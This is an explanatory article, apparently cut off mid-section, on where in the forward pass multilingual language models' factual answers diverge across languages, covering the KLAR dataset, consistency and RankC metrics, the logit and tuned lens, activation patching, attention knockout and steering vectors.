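# Where in the forward pass a language model's factual answers diverge between languages

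## What does it mean for a model's factual answers to diverge between languages?

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages to continue a text in any of them. The same model often answers a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Researchers call this cross-lingual factual inconsistency, and they are increasingly looking inside the models to find where the two answers diverge.

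*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in LLaMA2, a model Meta released in 2023. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. But the logit lens, a technique for reading off which words an unfinished computation favours, showed that partway through the computation the model favoured "Ottawa", in English. The error is therefore probably not due to a missing fact.

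The Canada error is part of a wider pattern. On a test of 2,619 facts, LLaMA2 was right 81% of the time in English, 77% in Catalan, 63% in Japanese and 54% in Chinese. English made up 89.7% of its training data.

LLaMA2 is an old model, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled many answers to each question from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, and still found unstable answers across languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) argues that as models have grown, the problem has shifted to harder tasks and rarer facts but has not disappeared. *SWORD* (2026) asked models to judge whether statements were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements, in contrast, stayed stable across languages even when the statements contained distorted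 facts, while those of LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral Nemo split into a Western and an Asian block. Outside researchers cannot inspect Gemini's internals, so what they have learned about where the divergence arises comes from open models, most of them small.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early English model by OpenAI, has 48 layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer.

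Every layer adds two updates to the hidden state it receives. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In models of this type, attention at each position can use only that token and earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Many researchers treat MLP blocks as a kind of memory that takes in a pattern in the hidden state and outputs information associated with it.

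After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A forward pass is one run from the input to these probabilities. If the answer takes several tokens, the model appends each token to the input and runs again to predict the next.

This arrangement gives "where" a fairly exact meaning. Whatever information the model uses to complete "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:" must reach the final position through attention at some layer. Researchers can therefore ask at which layer and position the right answer appears, fails to appear, or drops out.

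### How an English answer forms

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the object is the answer.

The best-known account of how a model gets from the first two to the third is for English. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, on about 1,200 questions that each model answered correctly. They disabled parts of the computation to see how the answers changed, and identified three successive steps.

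Factual recall begins with subject enrichment. As the last token of the subject's name passes through the early layers, its hidden state accumulates information related to the subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the state for "Iron Man" gives high scores to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring words for a hidden state and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention over the same layers reduced it by less than 30%, so they attribute the enrichment to the MLP blocks.

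The next step is relation propagation, in which information about what the question asks for moves to the final position. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking the final position from attending to chosen tokens, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking the tokens outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop at later layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

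In the last step, the final position, which by now carries the relation, extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Attention does most of the extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 questions, at least one attention update had the eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for the MLP blocks.

Geva and colleagues point out that reading hidden states as words is only an approximation, and a worse one in early layers. Two other limits matter more here. Both models were trained mainly on English, and every question was one the model answered correctly. The sequence therefore describes successful recall, and it cannot by itself show how recall fails or how it changes when the question is in Arabic.

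### Three stages at which a non-English answer can fail

When a question is in another language, the model has the extra work of connecting a name in, say, Arabic or Korean script with what it has stored about the entity, and then producing a word in the right language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as passing through a shared concept space, meaning middle-layer representations that are similar for the same content in different languages. The model maps the input into this space, processes it there, and converts the result back into words. The English-pivot hypothesis, which holds that this space is really English, is disputed. On the paper's account, errors can arise at three stages: subject resolution, retrieval and rendering.

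Subject resolution is working out which entity a name refers to. The first of three invented failures involving the fact that Vienna is the capital of Austria happens at this step. An Arabic prompt asks for the capital of *an-Nimsa*, the Arabic name for Austria, which doesn't resemble the English one. The model fails to connect the name with Austria, its hidden states come to resemble those for some other country, and it outputs Baghdad.

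Retrieval is finding the object that fits the subject and relation. Here, the same question is given in Korean, and the hidden states represent Austria. But the middle layers retrieve Salzburg, whereas the same model retrieves Vienna when prompted in English.

Rendering is turning the retrieved object into words of the output language. It fails when, for example, a Greek prompt leads to the right country and the middle layers favour "Vienna", but the last layers produce the Greek word for Venice. LLaMA2's answer of Toronto looks like this kind of failure.

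The person who asked sees only a wrong city in each of the three cases. Telling the cases apart requires measurements inside the model, and studies divide them differently. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures. Either the correct English answer never forms in the middle layers, or it forms but the model does not convert it into the language of the question. The first failure covers both subject resolution and retrieval. Liu and colleagues study the steps before and after retrieval, and leave the case in which the model lacks the fact outside the scope of their paper.

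If a model gets a fact wrong in every language, it lacks the fact, and there is no divergence to locate. Some apparent divergence is also noise. Models can give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, and *Knowledge Localization* found that this variation was significantly larger for languages with less training data. A single wrong answer in such a language is therefore weak evidence of a fault at any particular stage.

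### The KLAR dataset

Several of the studies use the same test questions, a dataset called KLAR that Wang and colleagues built from BMLAMA-17, an earlier collection in 17 languages. BMLAMA-17 had two drawbacks for them. In many of its sentences, the object to be predicted is in the middle, and a model that only predicts the next token cannot use the words after it. Many of its relations also allow several right answers. Most countries border more than one other country, for example, so a model could name a true neighbour and still be marked wrong.

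Wang and colleagues kept the facts and rewrote each prompt as a question followed by "The answer is:", so that the object comes last whatever the language's word order. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo draft five English templates per relation and translate them into the other 16 languages. They reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and checked the rest by translating them back into English. They removed relations with several correct answers or fewer than 30 facts, which left 2,619 facts in 20 relations, each fact available in all 17 languages.

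The fixed ending affects how many facts can be compared in each language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) used an older collection of ordinary sentences as templates and, for models that predict the next token, could keep only those that ended in the object. This left XGLM, one such model, with 1,812 correctly answered facts in English and 6 in Japanese. Part of that gap must come from XGLM's weakness in Japanese. But the template restriction probably contributed too, because mT5, which has a different design and could use every template, got 358 Japanese facts right despite getting fewer English ones right than XGLM.

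Four geographic relations (official language, capital, capital of, continent) supply 1,362 of KLAR's 2,619 facts, and official languages alone supply 602. Only 46 prompts are about people's occupations. Results on KLAR are therefore mostly about well-known places, and if inconsistency has moved towards rarer facts, KLAR will miss much of it.

The studies also don't all use the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues used all of it in their work on entity alignment. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, used 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,742 facts in five. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the dataset has the same name.

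Studies also differ in how they score answers. Older work often counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, but this can count wrong answers as correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese question about which continent the Vinson Massif is on. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, answered South America instead of Antarctica, and the Chinese words for the two share their first token. In English, Antwerp and Antananarivo both begin with the token "Ant". Scoring on KLAR therefore generally uses the full answer.

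### Accuracy, consistency and RankC

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the fraction of tested facts that the model gets right in a language. It doesn't measure whether the model gets the *same* facts right in two languages.

Consistency does. It is the number of facts answered correctly in both of two languages, divided by the number answered correctly in at least one:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{correct in both}}{\text{correct in at least one}}.$$

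Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 80 right in English, 50 right in Catalan and 48 right in both. The number right in at least one language is 80 + 50 − 48 = 82, and consistency is 48/82, or 0.59. The model gets 32 facts right only in English and 2 only in Catalan. The 32 matter most for finding the fault, because the English run shows that the model can produce the answer.

A score of 0.59 is close to the highest possible here. The model got only 50 facts right in Catalan, so at most 50 can be right in both languages, and at least 80 are right in one or the other. Consistency therefore cannot exceed 50/80, or 0.625. In general, the ceiling is the lower accuracy divided by the higher. If the 50 Catalan successes fell on facts at random, the expected overlap with the English successes would be 40, and consistency would be 40/90, or 0.44. So this imaginary model also gets nearly all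 of its Catalan successes right in English, and its low score is nearly all due to the facts it misses in Catalan.

Accuracy also limits consistency in real models. LLaMA2's accuracies of 81% in English and 54% in Chinese cap consistency for that pair at roughly 0.66, whichever facts overlap. Liu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B, an English-centred model, through pretraining and found that consistency with English rose and fell with accuracy in the other language. When the model recalled a fact in the other language, it almost always recalled it in English too. A rise in consistency may therefore mean only that the weaker language has improved.

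Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure to get away from this dependence. RankC compares how a model ranks the same list of candidate answers in two languages, whether or not the top candidate is correct. For each length $j$ it takes the top $j$ candidates in both languages and computes the share that they have in common, written P@$j$. It then averages these shares with weights that fall off steeply, so that agreement at the top counts most. With $N$ candidates,

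$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot \text{P@}j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}},$$

and RankC is the mean of this score over all questions.

The paper's example is a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. In English the model ranks Italian, English, Russian; in Spanish it ranks the equivalents of Italian, Russian, English. The two lists have the same top candidate, one of the top two in common, and the same top three, so the shares are 1, ½ and 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88. The score is high even though the model is wrong in both languages, since the film is in English. The consistency measure would not count this question, because neither answer is correct.

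With ten candidates per question, a model that always ranked the same candidate first in both languages would have a RankC of at least about 63%, which Qi and colleagues treat as high. The models they tested averaged far less, with 25% for BLOOM-3b and about 32% for mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large.

Counting shared errors as agreement is useful for testing whether two languages draw on the same stored associations, but unhelpful for fact-checking. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) objects to symmetric agreement scores for this reason. It proposes a one-directional score instead, the fraction of items a model gets right in English that it also gets right in the other language. In the Catalan example this score is 48/80, or 0.60, and low accuracy in Catalan also caps it.

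Wang and colleagues rejected RankC for a different reason, that it relies on next-token prediction. This doesn't quite match Qi and colleagues' description, in which RankC scores every token of a candidate. The list of candidates seems to be the bigger limitation. A model that ranks ten given words never has to produce the answer in Chinese or Greek unaided, so RankC can miss failures like answering Toronto instead of Ottawa.

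## How can researchers tell at which layer an answer goes wrong?

Accuracy, consistency and RankC compare a model's outputs, so they can show that two languages diverge but not where in the forward pass it happens. To find the layer, researchers study the hidden states. Some methods only read the states, either by turning them into words or by comparing them across languages. Others change a state partway through a run and measure the effect on the answer. Reading the states takes little compute and works equally well on questions the model gets wrong, but only changing a state can show that it affects the answer.

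### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

A model normally turns a hidden state into words once, after the last layer. It rescales the state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps after an earlier layer $\ell$:

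$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_n^{\ell})\right),$$

where $x_n^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at the final position $n$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what this amounts to. Since each layer only adds updates, the last hidden state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus all the later updates. The logit lens sets those later updates to zero.

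To study the Canada question, a researcher runs the Chinese prompt, applies the lens after every layer and ranks the vocabulary by probability, with rank 1 the most probable. The researcher then records the ranks of the right object in English, the right object in Chinese, and the wrong answer that the model finally gave. The ranks below are invented, for a model with 32 layers, but they follow the pattern that Wang and colleagues plotted for LLaMA2's wrong answers.

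| After layer | "Ottawa" in English | "Ottawa" in Chinese | "Toronto" in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,400 | 12,700 | 13,100 |
| 14 | 310 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| 20 | 3 | 140 | 260 |
| 27 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 32 | 48 | 2 | 1 |

By layer 27 the English word "Ottawa" ranks first, so the model has probably retrieved the right object. The English word then drops down the list, as it should when the output language is Chinese, but the Chinese word for Toronto overtakes the Chinese word for Ottawa. A researcher would call this a rendering failure. If the model had failed earlier, "Ottawa" would have stayed far down the list in every row.

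The table leaves out the rank of "Toronto" in English. If it were already a close second at layer 27, the retrieval would have been uncertain, and the last layers would have switched the answer with only a small change. Wang and colleagues tracked the same three ranks as the table, so their curves cannot rule this out.

Ranks also don't show how close two words' probabilities are. Two words with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 get ranks 1 and 2, and so do two words with 0.90 and 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against using rank and accuracy in exploratory work for a related reason. Many components each contribute a little to an answer, and a rank changes only when one of them moves the answer past another word. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, which changes smoothly.

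### Where the logit lens misleads

A lens reading shows which tokens a hidden state favours, but it doesn't show how later layers will use that state. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Readings from the early layers are the least reliable. Training adjusts only the last hidden state to suit the unembedding matrix, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly very common ones, whatever the text. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, used only the last ten layers for this reason. Lu and colleagues also call early-layer readings questionable.

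Subject resolution takes place largely in the early layers, at the subject's own tokens, while cross-lingual studies usually apply the logit lens at the final position. Researchers can apply it to the subject instead, but the "Iron Man" reading that Geva and colleagues give comes from a late layer, 40 of 48. The lens is therefore least informative about subject resolution. "Vienna" never rises at the final position, whether a model takes the Arabic name for Austria to mean another country or identifies Austria and retrieves the wrong city.

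Some models give poor readings even in later layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the top-ranked token was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. Wang and colleagues, who studied BLOOM and LLaMA2, describe BLOOM's middle layers as harder to interpret and took their individual examples of failure from LLaMA2.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which transforms the hidden state before reading it:

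$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x + b_{\ell}).$$

For a tuned lens, researchers train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ separately for each layer, so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the readings much better predictors of the output, but it can also change the layer at which a computation seems to happen. When *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, the first visible sign of the computation under study appeared six layers earlier.

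The tuned lens can misplace the layer where answers diverge because it is trained to predict the model's final output. On the Canada prompt, it might show Toronto well before the model had stopped favouring Ottawa. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, suspect that the tuned lens collapses towards the output language in this way, though they also found that the ordinary logit lens assigns more probability to English than other ways of reading the same states. The training texts also affect the results. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted a related kind of learned lens to Ministral-3-8B, once on English texts and once on Chinese ones. The two versions gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, whereas refitting on new texts in the same language changed the top token for only 1% to 10%.

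### One token is not an answer

The logit lens gives probabilities for the next token only, so a study that scores complete answers at the output may still rank only their first tokens in the middle layers. That ranking can't separate answers that share a first token, such as Antwerp and Antananarivo, or the Chinese names for South America and Antarctica.

The problem is worse in some scripts than in others. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined how three model families split answers into tokens and found that in non-Latin scripts most first tokens are single characters, and the first token covers less of the answer. The first token of a Russian answer, for example, is often a single Cyrillic letter. If that token ranks first, the model may only be predicting some word that begins with that letter, so the ranks of an English object and its Russian equivalent don't measure quite the same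 thing.

Careful scoring reduces the problem. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a study of word translation, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) added up the probabilities of every token that could begin any accepted word for a concept, using a multilingual dictionary to find synonyms. They also made sure that no two of the words they compared could begin with the same token. Lu and colleagues used a looser rule, counting a middle-layer reading as correct if the top token occurred within the right answer, or the right answer within the token. This allows for answers split into several tokens, but taken literally it would also accept the letter "a" for Ottawa.

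### How averages hide different failures

Studies usually publish lens results as curves of the average rank at each layer. Wang and colleagues averaged over all languages and relations. In their curves for wrong answers, the correct object rises in rank in the middle layers, much as it does for correct answers, before the wrong object ranks above it.

An average like this can hide two different groups of errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly, and at some middle layer the right English object ranks first for 20 of them and 500th for the other 80. The average rank is about 400, as it would be if the object ranked 400th for every question. But the 20 errors where the object ranks first look like rendering failures, and none would if it always ranked 400th.

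Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers that Llama-3.2-3B gave in five languages by whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, the layer where it ranked highest on average. It ranked first for 21.7% of the errors.

The share of errors attributed to rendering depends on the layer at which researchers read the states. Among 1,877 wrong answers, the right English answer ranked first for 225 (12%) at layer 20, 407 (22%) at layer 21 and 957 (51%) at layer 26. The share stays between 22% and 25% from layer 21 to layer 25, so the estimate is fairly stable over that range. But researchers who read the states at layer 26 would attribute about half of the errors to rendering.

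### Comparing hidden states across languages

Another approach skips words altogether and measures how similar two hidden states are. Researchers run the same question in two languages, take the state $u$ at the final position of one run and the state $v$ from the same layer of the other, and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high value suggests that the model represents the two prompts alike, but you can't tell from it what they have in common. The vectors might be similar only because both prompts are questions about geography.

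Wang and colleagues compared a model's hidden states for a question about Canada's capital in one language with its states for the same question in another language, a question about Spain's capital, and a question about Spain's official language. At a layer where all three similarities are equal, the states don't yet reflect what the question is about. Once the similarity to the official-language question falls below the other two, the states must carry information about the relation. Once the similarity to the Spanish capital question also falls below that of the translated question, they carry information about the particular fact.

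The wording of a prompt can distort the result. KLAR prompts all end in a colon, which LLaMA2 usually treats as a separate token. The final position therefore holds the same token in most languages, and this alone makes the states there similar in the early layers. Japanese and Chinese use a different colon character, and their early similarity with English is lower. BLOOM often joins the colon to the word before it, and its early similarities are also lower. Low similarity in the early layers therefore does not show that the model has failed to identify the subject.

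Outlier dimensions can also inflate the measure. Belrose and colleagues found that hidden states often have a few dimensions with very large variation, and in Pythia 12B, an English model, two such dimensions dominate from layer 4 onwards. If these dimensions take similar values for every prompt, any two states will look alike. This would raise all three of Wang and colleagues' curves, so the gaps between the curves are more informative than the height of any one.

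### Activation patching

Both lens readings and similarities are observations, and neither shows that the model uses what they pick up. To test that, researchers use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. They run the model on a source prompt $S$ and save its states. Then they run it on a target prompt $T$, but after layer $\ell$ they overwrite the state at a chosen position with the saved one,

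$$x_i^{\ell}(T) \leftarrow x_{i'}^{\ell}(S),$$

and let the remaining layers continue as usual. Any change in the answer comes from the copied state. Repeating this at every layer shows when the state begins to carry the information that sets the two prompts apart.

Dumas and colleagues give an example with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2. Their source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and their target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt contains five example translations. They copied the state at the final position from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs.

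| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying a state in the early layers makes no difference, because the later layers still get the information they need from the target prompt through attention. A state copied from layer 12 already specifies Italian as the output language, and later layers don't overwrite that. But it doesn't yet carry the concept, so the model takes "lemon" from the target prompt. From layer 17, the copied state carries the concept as well. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least in translation. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions.

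The disagreement fits a general limit of patching, which detects only what differs between the two prompts and gives results that hold only for prompts of that kind. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of prompts with "The Colosseum is in". Copying states from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds where it handles the language of the prompt and may miss where it recalls the fact.

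Patching could in principle locate the fault. A researcher would copy a middle-layer state from the English run on the Canada question into the Chinese run. If the answer became correct, the later layers would be able to turn a good state into a correct answer, so the fault would lie earlier. If the model still answered Toronto, the fault would lie in the later layers. However, the English state may also carry the instruction to answer in English, as the Italian states did in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, and the patched model might then output "Ottawa" in English. The prompts also have different numbers of tokens, so the positions before the last one don't line up.

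The direction of the copy also matters. Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If the answer requires both the subject and the relation, and the failing prompt lacks both, restoring only one won't recover the answer, but damaging either one in a successful run makes the answer wrong. Some models also have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

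Lu and colleagues expressed the strength of a patch as the fraction of a lost probability that it recovers:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A component's effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when its clean value is restored. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.20 after one component is restored, that component's effect is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. In layers 22 to 25 of Llama-3.2-3B, the average effect was 9.8% for MLP blocks and 2.7% for attention. These averages come from questions that the model answered correctly, so they show which components contribute to successful recall and give no direct evidence about failures.

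A study can also run patching and the logit lens on the same prompts and check whether they agree. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) did this for the choice of output language. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens probability of Latin-script tokens was about 0.50 up to layer 15 and 0.94 by layer 19. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or less through layer 23 and then rose. The layers where patching began to change the output mostly matched the layers where these probabilities rose, so in this case the lens was a fair guide to which layers had a causal effect.

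### Blocking attention between positions

Geva and colleagues block attention to chosen tokens, a method they call attention knockout. At a given layer, each position divides its attention among itself and the earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. To block the subject, for example, the researcher sets the final position's weights on the subject's tokens to zero.

Researchers block several layers in a row because neighbouring layers can carry the same information, and blocking only one may have little effect. Lu and colleagues moved a window of six layers through the model, so a drop in probability locates the transfer only to within a few layers. They also marked by hand the words that express the relation, whereas Geva and colleagues had counted everything outside the subject's name as the relation.

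Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak around a blocked connection. If the final position cannot attend to the subject at layer 15, it may still get the information from other tokens that picked it up at layer 8. A large drop is therefore good evidence that a connection matters, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it does not. The method can show that information from the subject's tokens reaches the final position at the usual layers, but it reveals little about what that information is. A model that has mistaken Austria for another country would pass on the wrong information by the same route.

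### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to hidden states during a run to push the model towards some behaviour. The usual way to make one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, average the hidden states at one layer for each set, and subtract. Lu and colleagues wanted a vector for translating, so they used a set $\mathcal{T}$ of explicit translation requests and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of factual questions:

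$$\Delta^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{T}} x_p^{\ell} \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{C}} x_p^{\ell}.$$

Averaging should cancel features specific to single prompts, such as the country or animal, and leave the difference between translating and recalling. The researchers then added $\Delta^{\ell}$ to the state at the final position while the model answered a factual question in a language such as Japanese. If answers improve, this suggests that the model had the right object but was not translating it well.

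Adding the vector improved the answers, but this doesn't show that its absence caused the errors, because the vector may help in some other way. Lu and colleagues report a sign of this. Their translation vector also increased how often the lens found the right *English* answer in the middle layers, which shouldn't happen if the vector only helps the model translate answers. Before the intervention, the top token was sometimes nonsense such as "WHAT", and afterwards it was a sensible answer such as "mammals". They suggest that the vector reduces confusion in the later layers and possibly strengthens the model's tendency to go through English.

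This side effect also makes their success rate harder to interpret. They measure the share of questions answered correctly among those with a correct English reading, but the steering vector changes which questions have one, so the rates before and after steering may cover different questions.

The layer where steering works best also need not be the layer where the answer goes wrong. Lu and colleagues tried adding their translation vector at several layers and kept the one that scored highest on a validation set. This was layer 21 when they used the translation vector alone, but layer 25 when they also added a second vector, meant to strengthen recall, at layer 3.

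## How does a multilingual model recall a fact when it answers correctly?

To find where recall goes wrong, researchers first need to know how it works when the answer is right. Geva and colleagues described this for English questions asked of English-centred models. Three later studies examined correct answers in other languages. Wang and colleagues compared hidden states across languages and read them with the logit lens, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens and then disabled parts of the model, and Fierro and colleagues copied hidden states from one run into another. All three found that the relation comes before the object in the forward pass, but they differ on when the output language enters.

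### Relation, object and output language in LLaMA2 and BLOOM

Wang and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in 7. English makes up almost 90% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's, so any pattern that both models show probably doesn't depend on the training data being overwhelmingly English.

Their main test compares the hidden states for a question about the capital of Canada in one language with those for three questions in another language, about the capital of Canada, the capital of Spain and the official language of Spain.

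Around layer 9, in both models, the similarity between questions with different relations falls sharply, while the other two similarities stay close together. By then the final position has information about the relation, and that information looks much the same for English and Chinese questions. From layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, the similarity between the Canada and Spain questions falls too. Questions about the same fact remain similar until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM. Wang and colleagues call these phases relation processing, object extraction and language transition. The similarity between an English question and its translation peaks at about 0.8 in the middle layers, and the same rise and fall appears for languages as different as English and Arabic.

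The second phase has another possible explanation. The facts about the capitals of Canada and Spain differ in their subjects (the countries) as well as their objects (the cities), so the drop at layer 12 could mean only that "Canada" has reached the final position, before the model has retrieved "Ottawa".

The logit lens gives separate evidence that the object appears at about this point. For correct answers, the rank of the right object improves steeply from layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, both for the English word and for the word in the output language. After layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English word falls in rank while the word in the output language keeps rising. The two methods put the boundaries at the same layers, although both only read the hidden states.

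The phases also take up very different shares of the two models. Object extraction spans 16 of LLaMA2's 32 layers but only 4 of BLOOM's 24. The models differ in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which is responsible.

### English on the way to a Japanese answer

Lu and colleagues built their own question set by having o1, an OpenAI model, list 50 English pairs of subject and answer for each of ten relations, such as a country's currency, an animal's biological class or the instrument a musician plays. They asked for facts from around the world, so the set includes the Japanese composer Joe Hisaishi. After checking every fact and translation by hand, they had 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Most prompts are unfinished sentences for the model to complete, such as "The main religion in Thailand is".

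Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, completed 508 of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly (21.3%). In the correct Japanese cases, the English answer starts to climb the lens rankings around layer 10 and is the top prediction, on average, at layer 21. The Japanese answer keeps rising after that and overtakes the English answer only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the fact in a space close to English and then converts the answer.

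The Japanese curves for correct answers are based on few questions. On the held-out test questions, the unmodified model was right about 46% of the time in French and 36% in Spanish, but 10% in Korean, 6% in Japanese and 2% in Chinese. If the Japanese rate is similar across the whole question set, the curves average only about 30 questions.

The English answer ranked first at layer 21 for 385 of the 508 correct answers (76%), compared with 22% of the wrong answers. French and Spanish must account for roughly four-fifths of the correct answers, and some of their answers are spelled the same in English, which limits what the pooled counts can show. If the answer is "piano", a lens reading of "piano" could reflect either an English intermediate step or a French one.

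The English word ranks first in at most 80% of correct answers at any one layer. That peak is at layer 22, and the share is 55% at layers 20 and 27. In the remaining cases, the English word may have ranked second, the lens may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer without passing through English.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct non-English answers depend on the components that produce English ones. An attention layer consists of several heads, which attend to the prompt in parallel and each add their own update. For each relation, such as a book's original language or an animal's class, the researchers used activation patching on correct English answers to find the five heads that mattered most. These heads differed between relations. Disabling a relation's five heads significantly reduced accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly in another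 language, but had little or no effect on questions it had answered wrongly.

This is stronger evidence than the lens readings because it shows that the successful runs use the same heads as English recall. It doesn't show that those heads output an English word, since they could output a representation that later layers can turn into a word in any language.

Information also seems to reach the final position in the same way across languages. In both English and non-English prompts, blocking attention to the subject or the relation words lowers the probability of the answer mainly when done in layers 10 to 20.

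### Which steps work across languages

Fierro and colleagues studied three models with much more multilingual training than LLaMA2. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion parameters, 42 layers) predict the next token in the way described so far. In the third, mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters), an encoder first processes the whole prompt, and a separate decoder then writes the answer while attending to the encoder's final output.

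The questions came from mPARAREL, a multilingual collection with several paraphrases of each relation. The researchers included a fact if the model answered at least one paraphrase correctly, and they used a paraphrase that had worked. Their results therefore describe recall under favourable wording. There were few facts to analyse in languages where the models performed poorly. EuroLLM had 2,332 correct facts in English and 31 in Persian.

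Much of Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall in English also holds for multilingual models. When Fierro and colleagues corrupted the subject's name with random noise and then restored parts of the original run, the early MLP blocks at the subject's last token helped to recover the answer in EuroLLM and mT5, with very similar patterns across languages. XGLM showed no such early site, even in English. In all three models, information from the subject's tokens reached the final position mostly in later layers. The timing was less regular than in GPT-2 for information from the rest of the prompt, which includes the relation. Blocking this information hurt predictions most in XGLM's early layers but still had an effect through the last layers, while in EuroLLM and mT5 the effect peaked once early and once late.

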